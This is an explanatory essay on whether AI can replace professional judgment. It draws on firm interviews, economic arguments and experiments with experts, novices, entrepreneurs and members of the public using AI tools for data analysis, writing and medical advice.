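# Whether AI can replace professional work that depends on judgment, experience and domain knowledge

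## The argument and its four claims

Professional judgment means deciding what to do when rules and data do not determine the answer, as an experienced practitioner would. A doctor uses it to choose between two reasonable treatments, and a lawyer uses it to advise a client whether to settle a case. It depends on domain knowledge, which is what someone has learned from training and practice in a field. Some of this knowledge is in textbooks, but some is tacit, meaning that people use it but have not written it down and often cannot fully state it.

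Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft contracts, summarise case files and suggest diagnoses. AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a browser or code. Practitioners, economists and philosophers disagree about whether such systems can replace the part of professional work that depends on judgment. Many practitioners argue that AI is only as good as the questions and field knowledge that people bring to it, so judgment will stay with people.

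### The view from inside the firms

Solon and McBurney's research at King's College London, described in the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA in 2026, draws on interviews with senior managers and partners at 11 professional service firms, from global names to boutique practices. Language models are sensitive to the exact question and the information that comes with it. They also hallucinate, producing false statements as fluently as true ones. The firms therefore mostly use AI in the middle of a piece of work. Many interviewees described a 20-60-20 rule, in which people do the first 20% of a task, AI does the middle 60%, and people do the last 20%. People begin by working out what the problem is, then write and order the prompts. At the end, someone with domain knowledge assesses the result.

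The interviewees gave practical reasons for this. They found that AI drafts were much better when the prompts were long and detailed, and when the model was first given the firm's own documents. Otherwise, they found the content generic and unsuitable for high-level advice. They also said that clients pay for insight, context and somebody accountable, and that a firm cannot defend a high fee for advice that a machine mostly wrote.

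The interviewees sell judgment for a living. A partner who decided that AI judged as well as partners do would also be deciding that the fees were too high, and many of the firms insisted that they are not technology companies and must not become one. They may still be right, since they read the drafts and probably know better than outsiders what is wrong with them. But interviews record only what firms do and believe. The 20-60-20 rule is a rule of thumb, and nobody measured what would happen to the work if a firm dropped the last fifth. Several interviewees also argued that if human judgment were unnecessary, software companies would already have put the practices out of business, but licensing rules, clients' habits and slow change could also explain why that hasn't happened. Solon and McBurney hedge the point themselves, writing that AI has not replaced human judgment "so far at least".

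### Four claims in one argument

The argument contains four claims, and any of them could fail while the others held:

- The framing claim: someone with expertise must pose the right question or define the task.
- The context claim: someone must supply facts, aims and standards that are not in the written materials.
- The checking claim: someone with expertise must tell sound output from output that only looks sound.
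- The responsibility claim: a person must answer for the result to clients, courts or regulators.

Suppose the director of a small manufacturer asks a lawyer, who uses AI, whether it is safe to sign a five-year software contract. The lawyer frames the problem more usefully by asking what it would cost to leave after two years if the supplier raised its prices. The lawyer also has context that is missing from the sixty-page contract, having learned in a phone call that the manufacturer needs the system running by March and would accept a poor liability clause to get it. When the AI reports that the supplier will pay for any data breach, the lawyer checks and finds an appendix that limits "data breach" to the supplier's own servers, although the data will be on somebody else's. Finally, the lawyer signs the advice and is accountable for it. If it was negligent, the client can sue and the regulator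 can discipline the lawyer.

Unlike framing, context and checking, responsibility doesn't depend on what an AI system is able to do. Even if an AI system could read contracts better than any lawyer, a client might still want a person they could sue.

### Where the argument comes from

The oldest strand is tacit knowledge. *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* recounts that Polanyi, a scientist and philosopher, started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". This was a practical obstacle for computing, because a programmer has to write out the steps of a task and cannot do so if nobody can state them. The economist David Autor made this point central to the study of automation. Wladawsky-Berger (2024) quotes his description of non-routine tasks requiring tacit knowledge as the Achilles' heel of computing before AI, a weakness Autor uses to set AI apart from the computing era.

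The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s on, described what experts have that rule-followers lack. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) sets out the model of skill he developed with Stuart Dreyfus. Novices follow explicit rules. Advanced beginners start to recognise patterns in situations, and competent performers choose a plan that determines what they attend to and what they ignore. Proficient performers see at once what kind of situation they are in but still deliberate about what to do. Experts act without deliberating in familiar situations. For example, a novice nurse works down a checklist of vital signs, while an experienced nurse notices a change in a patient's breathing or colour, often before the monitors detect anything.

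If that is right, asking experts for their rules cannot capture their expertise. The psychologist Fernand Gobet disputes the model. He argues that experts rely on a large store of learned patterns, which guide a selective search through possible next steps. That sounds much more like something a machine could acquire. The dispute is not settled, and Rousse has taken part in it by co-writing replies to Gobet.

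Rousse and Scapini also offer a strong current form of the argument. They say experts are becoming orchestrators who guide, assess and take responsibility for work that AI carries out, in ways that no algorithm can automate. They also say that people *should not* hand judgment and accountability to machines, which is a different claim that could be true even if machines judged well. They acknowledge that the arrangement is fragile, since AI may erode the entry-level jobs in which people acquire judgment.

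*The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2016) reaches a similar conclusion through economics. It treats AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction. When an input becomes cheaper, the things people use with it gain value and the things it replaces lose value. Cheap digital arithmetic, for example, raised demand for the other parts of digital cameras and cut demand for film chemicals. The paper divides a visit to the doctor into data (x-rays and blood tests), prediction (what will happen under treatment A or B), judgment (which treatment suits this patient's age, family and attitude to risk), action and outcome. As AI takes over prediction, diagnosis becomes cheaper and more frequent, more people face decisions about treatment, and demand for judgment rises.

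They admitted that the line between prediction and judgment is blurred, and one of their own examples shows how blurred it is. Engineers got cars to drive themselves by replacing rules with predictions of what a human driver would do. A reader objected under the post that the same approach works for ethical questions, since a machine that can predict what people would decide can adopt that decision. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) were more guarded in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, writing that prediction and judgment are complements "as long as judgment is not too difficult" and that in complex settings much depends on whether better prediction allows the decision itself to be automated. So the economics gives a clear answer only once we know whether AI can make the decision, which is the point in dispute.

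A recent version is the EPOCH framework by Isabella Loaiza and her colleague Rigobon, which MIT Sloan (2025) publicised. It is named after the initials of five groups of human capabilities: empathy; presence, which includes building networks; opinion, judgment and ethics; creativity; and hope and leadership.

Loaiza and Rigobon identified conditions in which AI does badly, such as small or biased data, cases far from the training data, and moral dilemmas. They then scored the tasks that make up American occupations on the capabilities needed in those conditions. Tasks added to the US occupational database in 2024 scored higher than the tasks already there or the ones that dropped out. This is decent evidence about where human work is moving, but much weaker evidence that AI cannot do the tasks, because the database records what people do and the study did not test AI on them.

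Pauli Pakarinen and Ruthanne Huising, who study professions, give the context claim its best theoretical support in *What AI Can't Know*, published in the Journal of Management Studies. They argue that expertise exists in relationships. A lawyer knows the law and also how to navigate a particular court, and that kind of knowledge never gets into the training data. Clients need someone to translate general advice into terms that fit them, and society still holds professionals responsible for that advice.

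### The Susskinds' reply

Richard Susskind, an adviser on law and technology, and the economist Daniel Susskind are the argument's best-known opponents. Their view grew out of a mistake they shared with developers of expert systems, who assumed that a task was safe from automation if the expert could not explain it. In the 1980s Richard Susskind helped build a legal expert system by having Phillip Capper, the leading authority on a British statute, explain how to apply it, and then turning the explanation into software. Garry Kasparov could not have explained how he played chess, but IBM's Deep Blue beat him in 1997 by examining up to 330 million moves a second.

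Susskind and Susskind (2018), in *The Future of the Professions*, define the "AI Fallacy" as the belief that a machine can match experts only by copying how they think. They say professionals commit it when they ask how a machine could ever exercise judgment. They think it is better to ask what problem judgment solves, and their answer is uncertainty. People go to professionals because they do not know what to do, and a machine may handle uncertainty better than a person does. Their example is a Stanford system that classified skin lesions as accurately as leading dermatologists by finding patterns across 129,450 past cases. Susskind (2018), in *AI, work and ‘outcome-thinking’*, reports that Richard Susskind told two thousand neurosurgeons that patients really want health, not neurosurgeons.

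The reply seriously weakens the inference from "experts cannot explain it" to "machines cannot do it", but it does not show that machines can do it. Chess has a winner, and a biopsy can settle what a lesion was, but it may never be clear to everyone whether the advice on the software contract was good. Part of the lawyer's job is also to work out with the client what "good" means. The Susskinds' examples mostly concern uncertainty about facts, which is a different problem from uncertainty about what to want. Reviewing their earlier book for the London School of Economics, one critic also found it surprising that someone with Richard Susskind's legal background had set liability and accountability aside.

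Daniel Susskind has since accepted, in *What Will Remain for People to Do*, that there may be "moral limits" to automation, meaning tasks that people believe a human ought to perform, for instance because only a human can be accountable. If people want a human judge because human judges decide better, a good enough machine removes that reason. The limit can hold if they want a human whatever the quality of the decisions, though Susskind expects improving machines to strain that conviction. Susskind has not softened on judgment itself, and told a 2025 conference that the belief that white-collar work is protected is an AI fallacy, according to UNLEASH's *There are going to be lots of jobs for people to do* (2025). Susskind is now a research professor at King's College London, where the interviews with the 11 firms also originated.

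### The gap in the logic

Written out in full, the practitioners' argument needs four steps:

1. What AI produces depends on what people put in.
2. What people put in has to be expert.
3. AI cannot supply it for itself.
4. This will go on being true.

The argument concludes that judgment stays with people. The interviews support its first step well, but AI's dependence on people doesn't establish that conclusion, just as a taxi's dependence on its passenger for the right address doesn't mean the passenger must know how to drive.

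The person who supplies the input may not have to be an expert. Detailed prompts work better, but a firm can turn a detailed prompt into a form that a junior or the client fills in. In the contract example, the person who knew about the March deadline was the director, who has no legal training. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, Autor sees an opportunity for AI to let a larger group of workers, with some complementary knowledge, take on high-stakes decisions now reserved for elite experts. Those workers would still need some knowledge, though less than the experts have.

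Whether AI can supply the input itself depends partly on access. The interviewees already point their models at the firm's document drive, so some of the context now arrives without a partner typing it. An AI agent could also ask the director about deadlines before reading a page. Tacit knowledge looks harder to supply, but there is direct evidence that AI can capture some of it. In the mathematics tutoring experiments of *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), language models studied experts' conversations with students and wrote down the tacit knowledge the experts used. Responses based on those write-ups were better than responses based on what the experts could state about their own practice. Novices who trained on the write-ups also closed a significant part of their gap with the experts. However, the method needed experts to produce the conversations,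 and it relied on transcripts, while a partner's feel for a nervous client mostly goes unrecorded.

Chess suggests that the arrangement may not last. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted "centaur" chess, in which a human and a machine play as a team, and for a time the team was stronger than the machine alone. Daniel Susskind notes that it is no longer clear what the human adds. Chess is a closed game with fixed rules, so although it shows that such a partnership can end, it is little help in predicting when a lawyer's partnership with AI would. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the human role should move towards specification, verification and oversight, but they concede that the remaining human advantages have been shrinking with each benchmark.

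### Tasks, jobs and professions

People who argue about "replacement" often mean different things. AI replaces a task when it does the work to the required standard without a professional. It replaces a job when an employer no longer needs the person. It replaces a profession when the public stops relying on its licensed practitioners, with their exclusive rights, for help. Susskind and Susskind insist on looking at tasks, since whole jobs do not disappear all at once, but their long-run prediction is about professions. They describe six ways society might share expertise, most of which still involve people. In one, a nurse uses a diagnostic system to do what once required a doctor, so doctors lose exclusive control of the task even though a human is still involved.

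A job does not shrink in proportion to the tasks it loses. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone does the other 10 percent. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans asks when that would be good news. A lawyer who no longer reviews documents may spend the time on strategy, so that the service improves, the price falls and more clients come. Or there may be less legal work and fewer lawyers. Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* models the hopeful case, in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others. Time freed by automation then goes into the remaining human tasks and can make them worth more. This matters for the practitioners' argument because judgment could stay with people even if only a tenth as many were employed.

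### What would count against each claim

The framing claim would be in doubt if people without domain knowledge, asking in their own words, got results from AI as good as experts get, or if AI alone chose questions that experts rated as highly as their own. Evidence that experts get better results than novices from the same system would support the claim, but only if domain knowledge, not practice with AI, explained the difference.

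The context claim would be seriously weakened if AI alone, with only ordinary access to the files and a chance to ask questions, matched a professional who knows the client. A comparison in which the brief already contains every relevant fact is a poor test, because a person has supplied the context.

If the checking claim is right, an expert who reviews AI output improves it. The claim fails if AI alone does as well as an expert using AI, or if the expert's corrections make the output worse as often as better. Margondai and colleagues report that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone, but they caution that the largest body of these experiments mostly tested older, simpler systems. The claim would also be weaker in fields where software can verify the work mechanically.

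No accuracy score can refute the responsibility claim. It would be refuted if a regulator licensed AI to act without a professional, an insurer covered AI acting that way, or clients accepted a company's warranty in place of a practitioner's signature. A firm could also keep the claim technically true by having one partner sign, and answer for, a thousand AI-written opinions a week that nobody had judged.

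## Experts and novices using the same AI agent

The checking claim matters most when AI produces work that looks finished but is wrong. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) studied a task on which that was likely to happen. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, recruited 20 professionals at one large technology company, five each from data science, design, product management and software engineering. All of them used the same AI agent, GitHub Copilot running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a real take-home test for data-science job applicants.

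In the test, candidates build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company, using data on their work, such as hours spent in meetings and on email. They submit a notebook, which combines code, its output and written explanation. No column in the data records who left, and the brief states that dealing with this is part of the task. Job applicants had several days to complete the test without AI, while the participants had 30 minutes with the agent.

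Ma and colleagues sorted people by a survey of their data-science experience and confidence, not by job title. Eight counted as experts (the five data scientists, two product managers and a software engineer) and twelve as novices. Many of the novices were senior in their own fields.

### Label leakage, step by step

A predictive model learns from past cases where the answer is known. Data scientists call the column that holds the answer the label and the columns used to predict it the features. Without a label, the model has nothing to learn, so the agent has to invent one. To see how that goes wrong, suppose a company's data on 100 employees has two columns, weekly hours worked in the evening and weekly hours in meetings.

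1. The agent needs a label, so it writes a rule: anyone who works more than ten evening hours a week counts as having left.
2. It trains a model on 80 of the employees, using both columns and the invented label.
3. The model finds a perfect pattern, which is that people with more than ten evening hours leave. This is the rule from step 1.
4. The agent tests the model on the other 20 employees. The model gets all 20 right, because the same rule produced their labels too.

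The notebook now shows 100% accuracy. Holding back some employees for testing is the standard way to avoid inflated results, but it doesn't help here because the invented rule applies to every employee.

Suppose the personnel department then finds the list of who left, and it names four of the 20 employees. The model had flagged five people, but only one of them left, so it was right about 13 employees and wrong about seven. Predicting that nobody would leave would have been right about 16.

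This is label leakage, in which the information the model predicts from already contains the answer. When Ma and colleagues gave the agent the whole brief in a single prompt, it made this mistake by default and reported accuracy of about 90% or more. Sound approaches include building the label from later weeks than the features, or stating that the figures are meaningless until someone supplies data on real departures. A common but inadequate fix is to delete the risk score that produced the label while keeping the columns used to calculate it, which still leak the answer.

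### What the experts and novices produced

The graders scored each notebook on completeness and validity. They checked completeness against the brief, which asked for a recommended method with reasons, working code, example outputs and a discussion of real-world use. For validity, they checked whether the notebook handled the missing label, the model and its evaluation soundly. The researchers also tested understanding with five questions, such as what was used in place of the missing label and whether the model had data leakage.

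Novices finished more of the task. Their notebooks were 14.6 percentage points more complete on average.

| | Experts (8) | Novices (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Working code from start to finish, with example outputs | 2 people | 6 people |
| Average validity score | 59% | 50% |
| Average understanding score | 51% | 22% |
| Leakage, among people who trained a model | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

The validity gap is less than one point on an eight-point scale and could easily be due to chance with so few people. The understanding gap is larger, but the experts' scores varied widely. No novice scored above 60%, while the experts ranged from zero (three of the eight) to full marks.

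Data leakage appeared in 11 of the 20 notebooks, or 11 of the 15 in which someone trained a model. None of those 11 people noticed it. The only two participants who recognised the problem were data scientists. Two novices also ended up with models that did not leak, but they had not recognised the problem.

Domain knowledge therefore looks necessary for spotting this flaw, but it was far from sufficient. The low-scoring experts had mostly handed the work over to the AI. One data scientist with more than ten years in the role gave the task to three sub-agents, looked at none of their intermediate reasoning, and ran out of time before reviewing the result. "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," this participant said, and added that this was how they usually worked. A firm that relies on experts to check AI output also needs to know whether they are doing so.

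Participants who checked the agent's work closely also finished less of the task. Four participants, all experts, questioned the agent's method when they reviewed its output, and their notebooks averaged 16% complete. Among the 18 participants whose understanding the researchers could score, the seven with the best understanding produced notebooks that were 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for the other eleven. Two designers handed in complete notebooks but scored zero on understanding, while a data scientist with a perfect understanding score finished an eighth of the task.

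Novices often relied on the agent to check its own work. One had agents criticise each other's work, and another asked whether the prototype met all the requirements in the brief. Both notebooks were complete, but neither person caught the leakage. The second check was unlikely to expose it, because a model with leakage can still meet every listed requirement. The researchers' own AI grader, a newer OpenAI model that proposed scores for humans to verify, also sometimes missed the leakage. The researchers corrected 15 of its 160 scores, mostly on the leakage item.

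People without AI were not reliable checkers either. In a separate exercise, participants reviewed a plan and a notebook with planted errors. Seventy percent of them noticed that the analysis wrongly filtered out employees who did not use the software under study. Nobody noticed that a passage interpreted correlations of around -0.005, which is practically zero, as a negative relationship, an error they could have caught by comparing the sentence with the number it described.

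People who said beforehand that they were comfortable delegating to agents ended the session more confident in their output (a correlation of 0.68), more engaged and more satisfied, but their notebooks were no more complete or valid. Seven of the twelve novices had described a more hands-on role for themselves in the survey than the researchers then observed, and none had described a less hands-on one. However, the survey question was about their usual work, and some acted differently because the task was unfamiliar.

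### How far the study can be trusted

Ma and colleagues call their findings hypothesis-generating, which seems right. The study covers 20 people from one company doing one task, and the participants rated their own expertise. Every participant used the agent, so the study has no evidence of what the experts would have done without it.

The half-hour limit probably understates the value of expertise, because anyone who stopped to look at the data had less time to finish. An expert with a day would presumably have done both. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (Ma, Koedinger and Wu, 2025), an earlier classroom study by three of the same researchers, suggests the same. It followed 36 graduate students who did data analysis with Google's Gemini assistant. In exercises of about 15 minutes, students with less technical experience did about as well as the others. In homework that ran over two weeks, technical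 experience predicted success again.

The choice of model may have the opposite effect. Anthropic has released stronger models since Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of them might refuse to report the meaningless accuracy figure or ask for the departure records. If it did, a novice's ignorance would no longer spoil the notebook, but the novice would still be unable to explain it to a client or defend it to a manager. Several participants raised this concern, and one designer said they would not generate the work in one go if they had to present it to the company's leadership and be responsible for it.

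The context claim has some support that would hold even with a better model. The data did not include who had left, which everyone needed to know, and no modelling skill could recover it. Somebody has to know that the personnel department has the list and be allowed to see it, but that person need not be a data scientist.

### Earlier experiments in which weaker workers gained most

The best-known earlier experiments seemed to show that AI helps the weakest workers most, so the gap between workers shrinks and expertise matters less. Researchers call this levelling, and they call the opposite pattern amplifying. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that the earlier productivity studies all tested chat or text-completion tools, so they are out of date as evidence about agents.

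Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, summarise the main studies of how much AI helps workers of different skill levels. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant. The agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Novices and lower-skilled agents gained 30 to 34%, while the most experienced gained little. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, the weaker half improved by about 43% and the stronger half by 17% on tasks that GPT-4 could do well.

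The customer-support result complicates the practitioners' argument. The assistant was trained on successful support agents' conversations, and it spread their practices to beginners. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that when the assistant went down, workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. The novices had apparently learned some of the experts' know-how from the assistant.

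The consulting experiment also included a task that the researchers chose because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. On that task, consultants with AI were 19% less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. Similar consultants used the same tool in the rest of the experiment, but its output was not reliable on this task.

In late 2025, Cruces and colleagues tested levelling on a wider range of people, 1,174 adults in Argentina. Participants received an email from their boss about a business problem, along with several sources of information, and had to write a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. Half had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Without AI, people with more education scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than those with less (a standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are). With AI, the gap was 0.139, about a quarter as large.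 When the people who had used AI answered follow-up questions without it, the gap between the two education groups was 0.200. The task needed no knowledge of any particular field or firm, so it is a fair test of whether AI makes up for general education, but it provides very little evidence about professional judgment, which depends mostly on knowledge that is not in the email.

### The Kenyan entrepreneurs and the "GenAI wall"

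Running a small business is far from a self-contained task. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group of Kenyan business owners access to an adviser powered by GPT-4. According to the team's own account in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the 640 owners in the study ran businesses such as car washes, food stalls and farms. Between May and November 2023, the owners with the adviser could ask it anything over WhatsApp, while the others received an online training guide.

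On average, the AI adviser made no detectable difference to revenue or profit. Owners who had performed in the bottom half beforehand did nearly 10% worse with it, while those in the top half did perhaps 15% better, though the estimate of the gain is less certain than that of the loss.

Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Everyone's advice mixed generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, with ideas suited to their own business. Weaker owners were more likely to follow the generic suggestions, which reduced their margins. Stronger owners chose ideas that suited their business. For example, a cybercafe owner rented gaming accessories to customers, and a car-wash owner sold cold sodas to people waiting for their cars.

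The Otis team's results are good evidence for the claims about checking and context. They count somewhat against the claim about framing, because the quality of their questions didn't separate the successful owners from the rest. However, the owners were using GPT-4, and most told it little about their business. An agent that could read the till records might have dropped the advice to cut prices on its own. For this reason, the Otis team suggest giving such tools more of the owner's own data.

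*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) examines whether AI lets people do work from another occupation. The study asked 78 employees at IG, a British financial trading company, to plan and then write investing articles for its website, a task that belongs to the firm's web analysts. Twelve of the participants were web analysts, 26 were marketing specialists, and 40 were software developers, data scientists and other technical staff. *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) gives the scores out of five for the work done with AI.

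| | Planning the article | Writing the article |
|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technical staff | 4.05 | 3.42 |

Marketing staff matched the analysts at both planning and writing. Technical staff matched them at planning but fell about 13% behind at writing, which is the "wall" in the paper's title. The paper's explanation is knowledge distance, meaning that AI bridges the gap between neighbouring occupations but not between distant ones, especially when the work is hands-on. People near the job know enough to find what they need in the AI's output and fill in the rest.

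The result fits badly with the professional firms' 20-60-20 rule, which leaves the start of a task to people, because outsiders at IG caught up with the analysts at that stage. However, IG had already chosen the kind of article and supplied the scoring chart, so the hardest part of framing the task was done before anyone began. The scores also measured clarity and writing competence, and a clear article can still give bad investment information. The comparison included only twelve analysts, so small differences between them and the marketing staff mean little.

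### What decides whether AI narrows or widens the gap

*Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI learning materials, offers the simplest explanation of these mixed results. Gaps narrowed when the AI supplied expertise that weaker users lacked, or when its output was reliably good for the task. They widened when users had to decide what to accept. This matches the narrower gaps in customer support and on the consultants' easier tasks, and the wider gaps among the Kenyan entrepreneurs and on the consultants' harder task. Ma and colleagues' hiring test also fits, because the agent's default answer was wrong and only someone with the right knowledge could tell.

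If that is right, how much expertise matters depends on the model as well as the profession, and a task can move from one group to the other when a better model comes out. A shrinking gap between experts and novices may then be a bad sign for professionals, because if everyone pastes in the AI's answers, everyone gets the score the AI would have gotten alone. Cruces and colleagues point out that scores in their experiment still varied widely among people with AI, so this had not happened there.

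What researchers measure also matters. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a 2026 replication of the hiring-test study. In it, 54 computer-science students built a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Some used an agent that edited their code, and others used a chatbot that offered only short generic snippets, so they had to write the code themselves. With the agent, students with weak backgrounds produced code as accurate as that of strong ones, so a grader who saw only the web pages would conclude that the agent had closed the gap. But on questions about how their own code worked, the stronger students did better, and agent users as a group did much worse than chatbot users.

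Students who checked and accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on comprehension, against 62% for those who let changes through automatically. The groups were small, with seven and six students, and the careful reviewers knew somewhat more to begin with. Better comprehension did not clearly lead to better work. When all the students then had to extend their page without the agent, those who had used it did about as well as the others, because they started with better code but knew it less well.

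### Field knowledge or practice with AI

Even where skilled users do better, their advantage might come from skill with AI, which anyone could learn. Two experiments gave conflicting results on this. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with or without a language model. The ability to draw out, filter and verify the model's output predicted who gained most, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who were poor at this gained little or even lost. By contrast, Ma and colleagues found that technical experience predicted success in a data-analysis course that used Gemini, and familiarity with AI did not.

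The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Anand and Idan's participants were learning something new, so few of them can have had much field knowledge. Their definition also depends heavily on the word "verify", and checking an answer usually takes some knowledge of the subject. Giving participants standard concept maps reduced the differences between them, which suggests that a firm could build part of the skill into its procedures.

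Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) has by far the most data, covering about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. Apparent novices at the task reached verified success, meaning success backed by hard evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code written 19% of the time, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else.

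Knowledge of the problem was the expertise that counted. An accountant who has never programmed but can say exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce rates as an expert. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. Programming skill had therefore become only a small advantage in programming, which weakens the case that professional expertise is safe, but knowing what the program was for still helped.

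Most of the gain came between the novice and intermediate levels, and mastery added only a little. If that holds in other fields, framing and checking the work might require a competent person, but not necessarily the firm's most senior one.

These figures call for caution because Anthropic sells the product and cannot see whether anybody used the code afterwards. Claude rated each user's expertise from the transcript, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, and AI classifiers judged success from the same transcript. A user could therefore look more expert because the session was going well. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, value and month to reduce such problems, but neither it nor Ma and colleagues randomly assigned expertise.

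## Members of the public asking chatbots for medical advice

A person who asks a chatbot about a bad headache usually has no medical training but knows the facts, such as when the pain started and what else feels wrong. If the framing claim is right, those facts are of little use until someone with training asks for them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial led from the University of Oxford, is the best-known test of what happens when nobody with training asks. It came out as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

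Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Each scenario described the symptoms along with details of the patient's life and medical history, some of them irrelevant. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK played the patient in up to two scenarios each. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers) or, as a control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to sites they trusted, usually the National Health Service website.

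Participants then answered two questions. The first asked which service they needed, on a five-point scale: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, accident and emergency, or an ambulance. The correct answer was the one the three doctors had unanimously agreed on. The second question asked which medical conditions were behind that choice, and participants got credit for naming at least one from a list that four other doctors had compiled. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the chatbots.

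| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a chatbot | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | under half | about the same as chatbot users |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. Both groups chose the right level of care about 43% of the time and tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. On their project page, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment. The results support this for naming the condition but not for choosing the level of care.

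Even alone, the chatbots were not very good at choosing care. Llama 3 named a relevant condition in 99.2% of its answers but picked the right service in only 48.8%, which was not significantly better than the people who used it. When people used the chatbots, the loss was mostly in identifying possible conditions. The scoring may exaggerate that loss slightly because it did not penalize wrong conditions, so a chatbot that listed several had more chances to be right. Participants listed 1.33 on average.

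### How the right answer got lost

The researchers also searched every conversation for relevant conditions. The chatbots named one in about 95% of cases when given the full scenario, but in about 69% when talking with a participant, a drop of roughly 26 percentage points. Participants then wrote down a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases. In at least 34% of cases, therefore, the chatbot named a relevant condition but the participant did not write one down.

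The team read 30 of the transcripts closely. In 16 of them, the user's opening message left out information the chatbot needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person playing a patient with gallstones did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others described almost the same headache to GPT-4o, with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that it had come on suddenly. GPT-4o correctly advised that user to seek emergency care but advised the other to lie down in a dark room, although both were playing patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage.

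Several users asked closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which gave the chatbot little opportunity to suggest anything else. The chatbots also made mistakes. One gave a user in Britain the Australian emergency number, and another built its reply around the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case.

The larger loss came from participants choosing badly among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of them were relevant. Of the conditions participants finally wrote down, 38.7% were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than chance. One participant justified a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident". If the checking claim is true, we would expect people without training to choose this poorly.

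### Who should ask the questions

One interpretation is that a trained person has to ask the questions. Doctors call this taking the history, and it accounts for much of diagnosis. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of them. Patients cannot be expected to know, for example, that how quickly a headache came on matters more than almost anything else about it.

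The other interpretation is that the software failed. Participants had every relevant fact in writing, and GPT-4o could have asked whether the headache came on suddenly. Bean and colleagues are open to this interpretation, since they write that AI systems for patients will need interviewing skills similar to those of doctors. Their trial doesn't show which interpretation is right, because no group described the symptoms to a doctor or used a chatbot set up to ask questions first.

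In another experiment in the same paper, a language model played the patient and consulted the same three chatbots. It named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants did, so the chatbots could do much better with a different kind of patient. But the simulated patients and the people did well in different scenarios. Results from stand-in patients are therefore a poor guide to results with real ones, and most of the evidence on AI that takes a patient's medical history comes from stand-ins.

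### AMIE with patient-actors

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, or AMIE, is a research system that interviews patients directly. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in Nature Medicine, lists its main trials. In the first, by Tu and colleagues, trained actors played patients in 159 scenarios and consulted AMIE or one of 20 primary care doctors by text chat. AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was right 78% of the time, compared with 66% for the doctors. In a later trial the actors could also share skin photographs, heart tracings and clinical documents, and the right diagnosis was among AMIE's top three 80% of the time, compared with 68% for the doctors. Google reports that AMIE also matched 21 primary care doctors at managing a disease over time.

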